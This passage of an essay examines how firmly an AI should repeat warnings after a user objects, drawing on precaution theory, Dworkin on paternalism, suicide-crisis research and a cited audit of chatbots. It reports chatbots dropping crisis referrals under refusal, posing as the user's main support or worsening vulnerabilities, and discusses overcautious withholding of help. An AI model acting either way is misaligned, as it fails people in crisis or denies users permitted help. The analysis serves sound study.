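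This principle rests on option theory, so it gives no reason to wait once there is nothing left to learn. It also applies only when someone can keep the situation from changing, but an infection keeps developing whatever the patient decides. After the objection, an AI following this principle would ask the patient to hold off on the first tablet until the clinic or pharmacist has answered.

The *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. Sunstein gives two grounds for it, neither of which depends on learning more later. The first is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, a mistake that precaution corrects. For example, a patient who hears "a small chance of a bleed in the brain" may treat that chance as zero. The AI can correct this mistake by describing the loss properly, and need not press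 the warning harder just because the loss is permanent. The second ground is that uncertainty is different from risk. When nobody knows the probabilities, there may be no expected value to appreciate.

Sunstein was writing about dangers such as global warming and terrorism, while a bleed is a catastrophe only for the person who has it. Even so, an AI following the second principle would name the worst outcome plainly and ask whether the doctor could prescribe a different antibiotic. It would also tell the patient which signs, such as black stools or a sudden severe headache, call for emergency care, which is useful even if the pharmacist has nothing to add.

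### When precaution is economically efficient

Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich, two of the economists behind the toxic-substance model, have tried to say when a precautionary rule would leave people better off by their own standards. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list three effects that may support one:

- The irreversibility effect is the gain from keeping a choice open when better information is coming.
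- The precautionary effect is the wish to prepare now for a future that has become riskier.
- Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds over and above the dislike of risk, as when someone would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture.

These don't make a general case for precaution. In the toxic-substance model, a coming report justifies cutting back early only for people who are prudent enough, and Gollier and colleagues found that this result is basically the same whether or not people can later reverse their accumulated exposure. So in that model, the case for cutting back early depends on people's attitude to a riskier future and has little to do with permanence. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that the rule "more uncertainty, so more flexibility" fits the irreversibility effect but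 has "a weak economic basis" overall. Other effects interfere, such as people's wish to carry more wealth into an uncertain future.

An AI can't observe a stranger's prudence or dislike of unknown odds. But it can tell the patient that nobody knows the odds for someone in their position, and ask whether they would prefer an antibiotic with better-known risks. Some patients will consider the unknown odds a strong reason to switch. A patient who doesn't mind them hasn't made an error that the AI should keep correcting.

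Gollier and Treich also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to justify protectionism. Something similar could happen with AI systems, because a company that fears lawsuits over harmful advice has a motive for strong warnings whether or not they help users.

### Risks on every side

The main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it forbids everything. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that, taken seriously, it "leads in no direction at all," because any step to reduce one risk can create another.

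The dispute over arsenic in American drinking water shows how the strong form of the precautionary principle can rule out both keeping a rule and tightening it. On the worst-case estimate, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might kill more than 100 people a year, so the principle seems to require the proposed limit of 10. But that limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Poorer people tend to be less healthy, and on the most pessimistic estimate every $7 million of regulatory spending leads to one death through lost income. The stricter limit might therefore kill about 30 people a year. It might also drive households to private wells that contain more arsenic. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, but the strong form requires only that a risk be possible, so it rules out both limits.

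Precaution can lead to this result through its expense, but also by depriving people of benefits, as when long testing keeps a useful drug off the market, or by replacing one danger with another, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal.

The warfarin case raises the same difficulty, because an AI that must avoid every possible risk can neither help the patient nor refuse. If it frightens the patient away from the antibiotic, the infection may spread, and a different antibiotic may not work or may cause an allergic reaction. The patient might even decide that warfarin is the dangerous drug and stop taking it, which risks a stroke. If the AI declines to draw up the timetable, the patient has to work out the doses alone.

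Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give clear advice because people look at only some of the dangers. They notice losses more than missed benefits, fear risks that come easily to mind and neglect probability. During the Washington sniper attacks of October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put them in more danger. A warning in a chat can have a similar effect when the AI has just described a bleed in detail and nobody has mentioned that the infection could get worse.

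### Permanent losses on both sides

Limiting the principle to irreversible harm doesn't remove the difficulty, because sometimes both choices are irreversible. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a society that delays replacing its coal plants may have to live with the damage, but one that replaces them can't get the money back if the damage turns out to be small.

Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, model a planner who can cut emissions once, at an unrecoverable cost. The pollutant decays at a rate that varies unpredictably, and the planner watches its level to decide when to act. If the uncertainty is small, no simple rule favors acting early, because the unrecoverable cost is a reason to wait while the lasting pollution is a reason to act. If the uncertainty is large enough, the planner should cut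 emissions at once, probably in part because damage in the model rises faster than the amount of pollution, so an unexpected increase does more harm than an equal decrease prevents.

The effect of uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. The economist Robert Pindyck, whose earlier work Saphores and Carr discuss, found that greater uncertainty about the future social costs of pollution was a reason to delay the investment. So even if we agree to be careful because we don't know enough, we still have to work out which choice is the careful one.

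For a patient with a severe kidney infection, taking the antibiotic might lead to a fatal bleed, and going without it might lead to permanent kidney damage. If the AI advises the patient to wait because a bleed is irreversible, it overlooks that the kidney damage would be irreversible too.

### What the replies establish

One defense of the precautionary principle concerns logic. Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 to have proved that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Peterson's version says, roughly, to prefer the act less likely to end in a "fatal" outcome, meaning any outcome past some threshold of badness. It applies when the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, and when the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson added two standard requirements, that preferences be consistently ordered and that no one prefer an act that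 never does better than the alternative. The proof also assumes an "Archimedean" condition, that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for worse chances among the nonfatal ones. These four assumptions cannot all hold together, and Peterson concluded that the precautionary principle should be rejected.

Boyer-Kassem makes three replies. First, Peterson's framework requires a complete list of outcomes, while many supporters think precaution matters most when surprises are possible, as with the chemicals that unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer. Second, the Archimedean condition holds only if people can trade fatal outcomes against ordinary ones, which believers in precaution deny. Third, Peterson's version counts only the most likely fatal outcome of each act.

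Boyer-Kassem illustrates the last reply with a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, with invented figures, that one repair method kills the crew in a single scenario with a 20% chance, while another kills them in any of six scenarios, each with a chance of about 8%. Peterson's rule selects the second method because 8% is lower than 20%, even though that method kills the crew about 48% of the time. No sensible supporter of precaution would agree with that choice. An AI could make the same mistake by warning only about the most likely serious harm and ignoring the combined chance of the others.

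These replies defeat Peterson's proof, but they don't answer Sunstein's objection. Boyer-Kassem doesn't claim to have shown that the principle is coherent, and even a coherent rule could leave the patient with the kidney infection no way to choose. Boyer-Kassem suggests that a better rule would weigh several fatal outcomes for each act by both likelihood and badness. Such a rule could compare the bleed with the kidney damage, but it would need at least rough likelihoods, which precaution was supposed to do without.

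A more practical reply is to require that precautions be proportionate. The philosopher David Resnik's version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls for "reasonable measures" against threats that are "plausible and serious." A plausible threat needs scientific support, such as a known mechanism, but no particular probability. Resnik counts reversibility as part of seriousness, and says that a reasonable measure should be effective, cost-effective and in proportion to the threat. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, rejects the strong form and denies that uncertainty alone justifies precaution, but still wants regulators to consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of finding out more. Requiring proportionate precautions avoids paralysis because a measure that creates a worse danger isn't reasonable, but the requirement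 is vague because someone has to judge what is proportionate.

The remaining reply restricts the worst-case rule to choices where only one side holds an irreparable loss. Gardiner's conditions come close to this, because they require the cautious choice to have an acceptable worst outcome. Taken literally, the restriction would hardly ever apply, because even the cautious choice usually carries some chance of irreparable loss. A patient who goes to the pharmacy, for example, could be hit by a car on the way. The restriction needs a probability threshold below which people ignore a danger, and Boyer-Kassem notes that precaution would be paralyzing without one. So even this version relies on probability, though it is much easier to judge that a danger is too unlikely to worry about than to judge whether its probability is 3% or 10%.

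### The version that a warning can use

The strong form fails as guidance for an AI, and unrestricted maximin does little better. The proportionate weak form remains defensible because it stops the AI from treating its own doubt as a reason to give way and requires only measures that are worth taking. It usually supports asking for a specific check, the third step of firmness. It doesn't support repeating a warning endlessly, because a measure has to be effective and a fifth identical warning wouldn't protect anyone.

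The worst-case rule can justify more firmness, but only when just one of the choices risks an irreparable loss. If the patient says that the untested sleep remedy is natural and therefore fine, the AI can keep to its advice and leave the remedy out of the timetable, because the patient loses very little by skipping it. With the severe kidney infection, both choices risk irreparable harm, so the AI should stop recommending delay and press the patient to speak to a doctor urgently about both dangers.

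The AI often won't know how serious a case is. A patient who writes only "urinary infection" may have mild discomfort or be seriously ill, so the AI should ask about fever and back pain before pressing for a delay.

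## The case from prior consent, and the example of self-harm

Option value and precaution can show that a person would do better to wait, but they don't justify continuing to press an adult who has already said no. One possible justification is that the person would have agreed to the pressure at an earlier, calmer moment. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1971) based an argument about law on this idea and singled out irreversible decisions for special treatment.

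### Insurance against one's own decisions

Dworkin was answering John Stuart Mill, who held that society may coerce adults to protect other people but never merely for their own good. Dworkin found two arguments in Mill. The first is that adults usually know their own interests better than officials do. Since adults are sometimes wrong, this supports only a presumption against interfering. The second is that choosing for oneself has value whether or not one chooses wisely. Dworkin considered the second argument stronger, but it can favor interference when people are about to destroy their own ability to choose.

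The easiest cases involve actual consent. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to free him, because he knows that the Sirens' song will enchant him. When he does ask to be freed, the crew are justified in refusing. Few people leave instructions like that, so Dworkin asks what fully rational people would agree to in advance. They would know that they are sometimes ignorant, frightened or weak-willed, and Dworkin thinks it would be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" against their own worst decisions.

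Such a policy would cover decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, and Dworkin adds that each factor is important. So a permanent but trivial loss, such as Sunstein's wisdom tooth, wouldn't qualify. Dworkin is most concerned with decisions that leave a person unable to make reasoned choices afterward, such as taking a drug that is addictive or destroys mental capacities. Even someone who cares only about their own freedom has a reason to insure against such decisions.

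### A waiting period instead of a ban

Suicide qualifies because it is irrevocable and because, as Dworkin observes, people usually decide on it when they are not thinking clearly and calmly. He sees no reason for rational people to accept an absolute prohibition, but he thinks they would accept an enforced waiting period, because everyone knows that great fear or depression can be temporary. He compares it to the waiting period for couples who file for divorce. He also imagines a board made up of a psychologist and a member chosen by the applicant, though he admits the idea is far-fetched. The board would have to meet the applicant, but the applicant wouldn't need its approval.

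A waiting period protects people from acting on a passing state of mind. A ban would also override a judgment they still hold after the wait, and people seem much less likely to agree to that in advance.

Nobody has agreed to any particular measure, so Dworkin describes the insurance policy as more or less a blank check and sets two limits on it. The first is that the burden of proof falls on whoever interferes. The authorities must show, to a high standard, what the harm is and how likely it is, and citizens don't have to show that their conduct is safe. Dworkin adapts a maxim from criminal law: "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." The second is the least restrictive alternative. If society can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense.

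Dworkin's rule puts the burden of proof on the AI to show that the two drugs are dangerous together, whereas the strong precautionary principle would have the warfarin patient prove that they are safe.

### From laws to warnings

Dworkin was writing about coercion, mostly by law, and a warning coerces nobody. For a smoker who doesn't know the facts, he recommends education and warnings. A first warning therefore doesn't need an insurance argument to justify it, and it is often the less restrictive alternative that his second limit requires.

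Repeating a warning needs a little more justification, because the person has now heard the facts. Dworkin discusses people who know the facts but give them too little weight. He often left his own seat belt unfastened, although he knew the odds, because he didn't "fully appreciate them in an emotionally genuine manner." He thinks people could agree to some interference in such cases if the danger is severe and weighing it accurately would change the person's mind. How much the interference takes away also matters, since having to wear a seat belt is a trivial restriction, while a ban on mountain climbing could remove something central to a person's life.

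By that standard, the warfarin patient would probably have agreed in advance to a second question about the blood test, which takes ten seconds to answer. They are less likely to have agreed to an AI withholding the timetable until they had called the clinic. Dworkin's examples of paternalism include laws that withhold support without coercing anyone in the ordinary sense, such as a rule that courts won't enforce a contract to become a slave. An AI that declines to help for the user's own good does something similar but milder, since the user can go elsewhere. Before declining, it should at least be able to name the harm and say roughly how likely it is.

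The weak point in this argument is that the rational person who agrees to the policy is hypothetical, and whoever wants to interfere decides what that person would agree to. Dworkin acknowledges the difficulty in the case of a Christian Scientist who would rather die than accept a blood transfusion. It is hard to show that this person is weighing things irrationally and not just differently.

An AI could partly avoid the problem by getting real consent. On a calm day, a user could tell it what usually helps and whom to call, and ask it to bring these up in a crisis even if the user objects. Clinicians already do something similar in safety planning, where they work with a patient to identify the patient's warning signs, ways of coping and sources of support (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*). If an AI later reminds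 the user of such a plan, it is repeating the user's own advice.

### How long a crisis lasts

A waiting period makes sense only if the state of mind passes. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (47.6%) said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. A smaller group had thought about it for a day or more. In India, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found that the process took a median of 30 minutes, and more than two hours for about a quarter of the people.

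Both studies relied on memory and included only people who went on to make an attempt, so they can't show how often a crisis passes without one. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, avoided these problems by questioning people as they went about their lives. For 42 days, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones, sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent to act faded faster than the desire to die, and about three-quarters of the participants most often rated their intent at zero. When the researchers used only surveys spaced hours apart, they estimated that severe desire to die lasted 9.5 hours, but with the ten-minute surveys they estimated 1.4 hours.

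So the worst of a crisis is usually short, though it can return. That supports Dworkin's reason for a waiting period but not his board, because someone who may act within minutes won't apply for a hearing. The delay has to come from whoever is in contact with the person at the time, and often someone is. Of the 82 Innsbruck patients, 63 had been in touch with another person between the first thought and the attempt, usually by phone and usually with a partner, relative or friend. A quarter of those 63 had told that person they wished to die. Someone could easily tell a chatbot this instead, since it is available at any hour.

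More than nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt have not died by suicide ten years later, although people sometimes assume that survivors will only die that way later. *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 41 studies and found that 2.8% of people had died by suicide within a year of a nonfatal attempt, 5.6% within five years and 7.4% within ten. These rates are high, and the first year is the most dangerous. The figures cover nonfatal attempts in general, not just those that somebody interrupted. They also count only deaths, so they don't show how many survivors were glad that they had lived, which is the most relevant fact for an argument from consent.

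In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), Michael Cholbi accepts for the sake of argument that paternalism could justify preventing a suicide, but denies that people who intervene deserve the benefit of the doubt. Most people with the known risk factors never attempt suicide, and one prominent researcher concluded that experts predict future suicidal thoughts about as well as a coin toss. Many treatments have modest effects, and treatment seems to work better when patients agree to it. Compulsory hospitalization can also leave a person with trauma, stigma and worse job prospects.

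These objections are strong against compulsion but much weaker against asking whether the person is safe tonight, since a chatbot that wrongly suspects danger does little harm by asking. Cholbi's point about agreement still applies to chatbots, because they can't make anyone accept help and need the person's cooperation.

### What chatbots do when a person declines help

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate and notes a small number of publicly documented cases, some now in court, in which teenagers in crisis turned to chatbots whose failures may have contributed to serious harm or death. It adds that the causes remain unclear.

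Researchers have found that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's caution. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, cite studies in which chatbots worsened users' psychological vulnerabilities as a conversation went on, though newer models did so less often. They also cite a study in which models gradually took on the role of a professional. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, tested twelve models on eight aspects of mental health support, including crisis response and resistance to a user's pressure to agree, and found that none did well on all eight.

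Nepal and colleagues ran the most direct test of firmness. In September 2026 they held 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts, from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intent to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a friend, the user declined, up to ten times. Then the user changed the subject to medieval history.

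Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, and in 99.7% of conversations the recommendation came in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 then kept up the recommendation through an average of 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. By that count, Opus 5.5 gave way almost at once, but the other measures make that conclusion less clear.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help (% of replies after a refusal) | Asked about safety (% of replies after a refusal) | Asked what made seeking help hard (% of replies after a refusal) | Recommended help again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
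|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 89.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

Opus 5.5 dropped the recommendation but not the subject. It asked about the user's safety every time, and in three-quarters of conversations it recommended outside help again later. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help and almost never asked whether the user was safe. (The script moved on as soon as a chatbot stopped recommending help, so the first three figures for Opus 5.5 describe little more than one reply per conversation.)

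Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what kept the user from accepting it. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues consider this a mistake, because programs that train laypeople in suicide prevention teach them to connect the person with help and not to become the main support themselves.

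Newer versions were less persistent than older ones in all five product lines that the researchers could compare, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. The researchers can't say why. They mention an argument that safety training makes chatbots insert crisis numbers where they don't belong, so developers may have been correcting for that. The simulated user gave the same refusals every time, and the researchers tested the models without the extra safeguards that a consumer app may add.

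The law has so far dealt mainly with the first response. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. According to Nepal and colleagues, current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses. New York and California also require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

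### When a reminder feels like rejection

The reminder laws are based on the premise that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember what it is. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026). They point to studies in which users knew their companion was not human and became strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Reminding an isolated person that their one source of comfort is a machine may make them lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo haven't shown that the reminders cause harm, and they call for research on when to send or pause them.

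Referrals can go wrong in a similar way. In an interview for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a mental health professional said that a chatbot that only gives a crisis number can make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them." *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that an abrupt refusal or scripted referral can do psychological harm and leave a distressed person more alone. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people about using AI in a mental health crisis, and one complained that it had mostly kept telling them to call a helpline.

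This evidence is thin because it comes from small groups and from argument, and it doesn't show that referrals are a bad idea. The professionals whom Tang and colleagues interviewed generally supported them. Ajmani and colleagues note that crisis lines such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line, reduce the immediate risk for people who call, but that showing the number in search results does little to get people to call. Many of their respondents had turned to AI because they couldn't get professional care or were afraid of burdening someone. A participant in the study by Tang and colleagues avoided 988 because it had once checked their location. If a chatbot asked what makes calling hard, rather than repeating the number, it might learn of such obstacles and could then suggest a friend or a doctor instead.

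### Continuing concern and repeated warnings

The best evidence on how to treat people who refuse help comes from a trial that did not involve AI. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) reports on 3,005 people admitted to psychiatric hospitals in San Francisco between 1969 and 1974 in a depressed or suicidal state. A month after discharge, 843 of them had declined further treatment or dropped out. The researchers randomly assigned these people to receive either no further contact or short letters from the staff member who had interviewed them in the hospital.

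Each patient was to receive 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often. The staff worded each letter differently, answered anything the patient had written back, and asked for nothing. In a typical letter, they wrote "we hope things are going well for you" and said they would be glad to get a note. During the first two years, the suicide rate was about twice as high in the group without letters as in the group that received them, and the difference in survival was statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.043). That difference was not significant over the full five years, and it had disappeared by the fourteenth year.

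About a quarter of the people who received letters wrote back appreciatively. One wrote, "I really appreciate your persistence and concern." Eleven asked for the letters to stop, and the staff stopped them. Some patients had refused help and were embarrassed to ask for it later, so they or their families turned to the letter writer to find a way back into care.

Pressing people to accept treatment has had less encouraging results. In a trial that Motto and Bostrom describe, Van Heeringen and colleagues used home visits to persuade people who had attempted suicide to attend outpatient care. Attendance rose from 43% to 53%, but the rate of repeated suicidal behavior over a year didn't differ significantly from the control group's. The two trials measured different outcomes, so they don't prove that concern works better than persuasion.

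Homan and colleagues pooled 23 trials of brief interventions after a suicide attempt and found fewer repeat attempts (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). But they combined therapy sessions with calls and postcards, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of staying in touch. It also doesn't apply directly to chatbots. The San Francisco letters came from a person who had spent hours talking with the patient, and a message from software may not mean as much.

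Still, the letters were persistent without being repetitive. A chatbot can also show continuing concern by accepting a refusal for now, continuing to talk and asking something new, such as whether the person is safe at the moment or whether a friend is awake, rather than answering each refusal with the same phone number. It can also ask the person to put anything dangerous out of reach. This creates a delay without forbidding anything, so it is probably the closest a chatbot can come to Dworkin's waiting period. GPT-5.6 Luna gave that kind of advice in 97.3% of its replies after a refusal, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 3.8%.

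An AI also has to stay concerned after the user changes the subject. If a crisis typically lasts an hour or more, ten messages about medieval history don't mean that it is over. In the audit, only 53.6% of the conversations included another recommendation of outside help after the user changed the subject.

On the ladder of firmness, continuing concern means moving from repeating the warning to asking for a specific check. Declining to help needs more care here than in the warfarin case. A chatbot should refuse any request that would make self-harm easier, however often the user asks, but it should keep talking to the user, who may need the contact most at that point.

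Dworkin's burden of proof also suggests that firmness should rise with the evidence of danger. In the audit, the chatbots met this standard only partly. When the user had stated an intent to act, they kept recommending help through only 1.26 more refusals than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead, but they returned to the recommendation later in 68.4% of conversations, compared with 40.0%. If a person has a passive wish to be dead and no intent to act, a chatbot can recommend help clearly, let a refusal stand for a while and then recommend help again. If the person says that they will act today, it should urge emergency help in every reply, even if the person finds that annoying, and keep asking whether they are safe.

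## The view that expected loss is enough, and where it tells an AI to stop

The expected-loss view is simpler than the arguments from option value, precaution and prior consent, which all seem to give permanent harm a special status. On this view, an AI should estimate how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much a warning could help, then choose whatever has the best expected result. Permanence makes a harm worse, so it justifies a firmer warning in the same way that pain or expense would, and the AI needs no separate rule for irreversible harm. The view also gives the AI a rule for when to stop pressing, which the other arguments leave vague.

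### Counting permanence once

In the pharmacist example, a harm that the patient could undo for 5 became a loss of 100 once it was permanent, and that change alone made the call worthwhile. If the AI also gave the harm extra weight for being permanent, it would count the same fact twice. The US Environmental Protection Agency warns its analysts about this kind of mistake and says that, ideally, they should measure each effect "once and only once" (EPA, 2017). For example, a survey of what people would pay to protect a lake may include benefits that analysts have already counted through house prices or the expense of visiting.

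The value of waiting is just as easy to count twice. Traeger compares two decision makers. The sophisticated one works out the best later choice for each thing they might learn, then compares the average result of waiting with the result of acting now. The naive one compares acting now with never acting. Only the naive one needs a correction, because the sophisticated one has already counted the value of waiting. The naive one should act now only if the net benefit of doing so exceeds the quasi-option value plus what Traeger calls the *simple option value*, which is the value of being able to act later even without learning anything.

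For the warfarin patient, taking the drug tonight is worth 2 more than never taking it. The quasi-option value is 8.8, and the simple option value is 1, because the patient could still take the drug after a delay that brought no new information. The naive patient must therefore compare 2 with the sum of the two option values, 9.8, and should wait. The sophisticated patient has already worked out that calling first is worth 9.8 and taking the drug tonight is worth 2, so they reach the same decision without adding any option values.

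It is a mistake to do the full calculation and then add the correction. Suppose again that the infection is getting worse, and waiting for the pharmacist does 10 units of harm. Calling is worth 0.8 and starting the tablets tonight is worth 2, so the patient should start them. An AI that added a premium of 8.8 to the value of calling because the harm is irreversible would get 9.6 and tell the patient to wait.

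The OECD chapter makes the same point about forests. It describes quasi-option value as "a reminder that decisions should be made rationally," not as a component of what a forest is worth, although authors often list it as one. The chapter adds that there is little sense in asking how large it is in general. The important question is whether the chance to wait and learn changes the decision.

Giving a permanent harm extra weight can be justified when the original estimate of the loss left permanence out. If an AI valued a bleed in the brain at the average hospital bill, for instance, it would miss most of what the patient stands to lose. The AI should add the missing weight by correcting the estimate, which also helps it compare the bleed with other dangers.

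### When nobody works out the tree

The best reply to the double-counting argument is that hardly anyone does the full calculation. A person with a new prescription doesn't list every choice and every answer a pharmacist might give, and it isn't obvious that an AI does either.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for the facts that would change a decision. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. In each task, a simulated person knew facts that were missing from the request and the records, but answered only specific questions. In one task, the model had to plan shared rides with two vehicles. One hidden fact was that vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best plan. Another was that vehicle 2 had to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but made no difference. A model that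 had thought through its options would have asked about vehicle 1.

Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of the facts that didn't. Without the hidden facts, their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks. When the models had all the facts from the start, the figure fell to between 5% and 28%. So they could usually make a workable plan once they had the facts, but they were poor at working out which facts they needed.

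People don't reliably volunteer the missing fact either. In sessions with 19 participants, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A patient who says "the doctor knows" may also be leaving out the blood test.

More thinking doesn't reliably help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as the researchers raised their reasoning effort. The extra effort seemed to go into writing a better answer to the request as it stood. On cooking tasks where the user had unstated preferences, a system that explicitly estimated the value of each question satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

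If an AI is likely to skip the calculation, a crude rule such as "before anything permanent, ask one specific question" may work better than advice to weigh everything. Some evidence from people supports such a rule. *When Friction Helps* (2026) reports that participants in a blockchain application made better moves when they had to confirm each one just before it became irreversible. Only 33% used the confirmation step to reject a move, so the pause may also have made people more careful in general. The question also has to come before the irreversible step, but according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents at the time worked through a task from start to finish and let the user inspect only the final result.

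But rules of thumb do worse than calculation when the stakes are known. Dong and colleagues tested agents on a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and correctly diagnosing a patient was worth 10. With a small penalty for each question, the agent that calculated the value of its questions scored 14.14. The best agent that asked until it reached a fixed, hand-tuned level of confidence scored 11.49. Across all their tasks, the calculating agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions.

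A chatbot rarely knows the stakes as precisely as a player in a guessing game does, so it may still need a rule of thumb. But because the rule is a substitute for the calculation, an AI that has already estimated the loss and considered a call to the clinic has no reason to add the rule's caution as well.

### When to stop pressing

Suppose a user has heard a warning and objected, and the AI is considering whether to press it again. The *n*th repetition does some good only if it changes what the user does, and qₙ is the chance that it will. If the user does change course, there are two possibilities. With probability p the warning is right, and the user avoids a loss of L. With probability 1 − p the warning is wrong, and the user loses D by heeding it. Each repetition also takes some of the user's time and patience, whatever the result, and a is the size of that burden. The expected gain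 from the *n*th repetition is

qₙ[pL − (1 − p)D] − a.

The AI should press again if the gain is positive and stop if it isn't. Confidence and firmness are separate in the formula, where p is the AI's confidence and the number of repetitions is a measure of its firmness.

In an invented example, the warning has a 10% chance of being right, heeding it would then avert a loss of 100, and each repetition causes a loss of 0.5. The AI is asking only for a check, so a user who heeds a wrong warning loses 2. The part in square brackets is then 10 − 1.8 = 8.2. If the chance of changing the user's mind is 30% on the first repetition, 10% on the second and 3% on the third, the gains are 1.96, 0.32 and −0.25, so the AI should repeat the warning twice and then stop.

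The table shows how this changes if the user supplies real evidence and p falls.

| Chance that the warning is right | Gain from first repetition | Gain from second | Gain from third | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.96 | 0.32 | −0.25 | Press twice |
| 5% | 0.43 | −0.19 | −0.41 | Press once |
| 1% | −0.79 | −0.60 | −0.53 | Stop at once |

The second row might describe a patient who says the clinic has lowered the warfarin dose but doesn't mention a blood test. The third might describe a patient with both a lower dose and a test on Thursday. In that case the part in square brackets is itself negative, so the AI should stop even if it is sure it could persuade the patient. But if the patient mentions taking aspirin every day and the AI raises its estimate to 20%, a third repetition becomes worthwhile, but only slightly, with a gain of 0.05.

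An objection without evidence, such as "It's fine," should lower q and leave p almost unchanged, because it suggests that the user will be hard to persuade but is little evidence about the drugs. An AI that lowers p instead has wrongly given in, even if it stops pressing at the right time, because it may then tell the user that the combination is probably safe. But a refusal can be weak evidence of safety. If most people who refuse twice have spoken to their doctor, a second refusal should lower p somewhat.

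Permanence affects the formula only through L. If the patient could undo the harm for 5, the part in square brackets would be negative (0.5 − 1.8), and the AI shouldn't repeat the warning at all. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, and q went on falling to 1% and then 0.3%, the AI should press four times before stopping. In this example, a loss ten times larger justifies only two more repetitions, because the chance of persuading the user falls with each one.

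Like the option value argument, the stopping rule favors pressing for a check over pressing for the AI's own conclusion. If the AI pressed the patient to give up the antibiotic, a patient who did so wrongly would lose its whole benefit of 12. The part in square brackets would then be 10 − 10.8, so even the first repetition would do more harm than good.

The rule as stated also covers only the next step. It assumes that each repetition is less likely to succeed than the last, which is reasonable if the AI says the same thing to the same person in the same mood. If the AI has a new reason, or the user comes back the next day with a bruise, q may rise again and the AI can return to the warning. *Proactive Service Agents* allows for this by treating silence as an action with its own value, because the agent can keep observing and speak later.

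### Models of asking and confirming

Several models from 2026 work much like the stopping rule. For example, Dong and colleagues' agent stops asking when no question is worth more than the burden of answering it. The models differ in what they add to the rule, and two of the additions are relevant to warnings.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a fact it needs, and can search the records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the fact is there, and if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that the next search will succeed starts at 30% and falls to 21%, 14%, 8% and 4% with each failure. While a question to the person is pending, the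 agent keeps searching as long as that chance, multiplied by what a success would save, exceeds the expense of a search.

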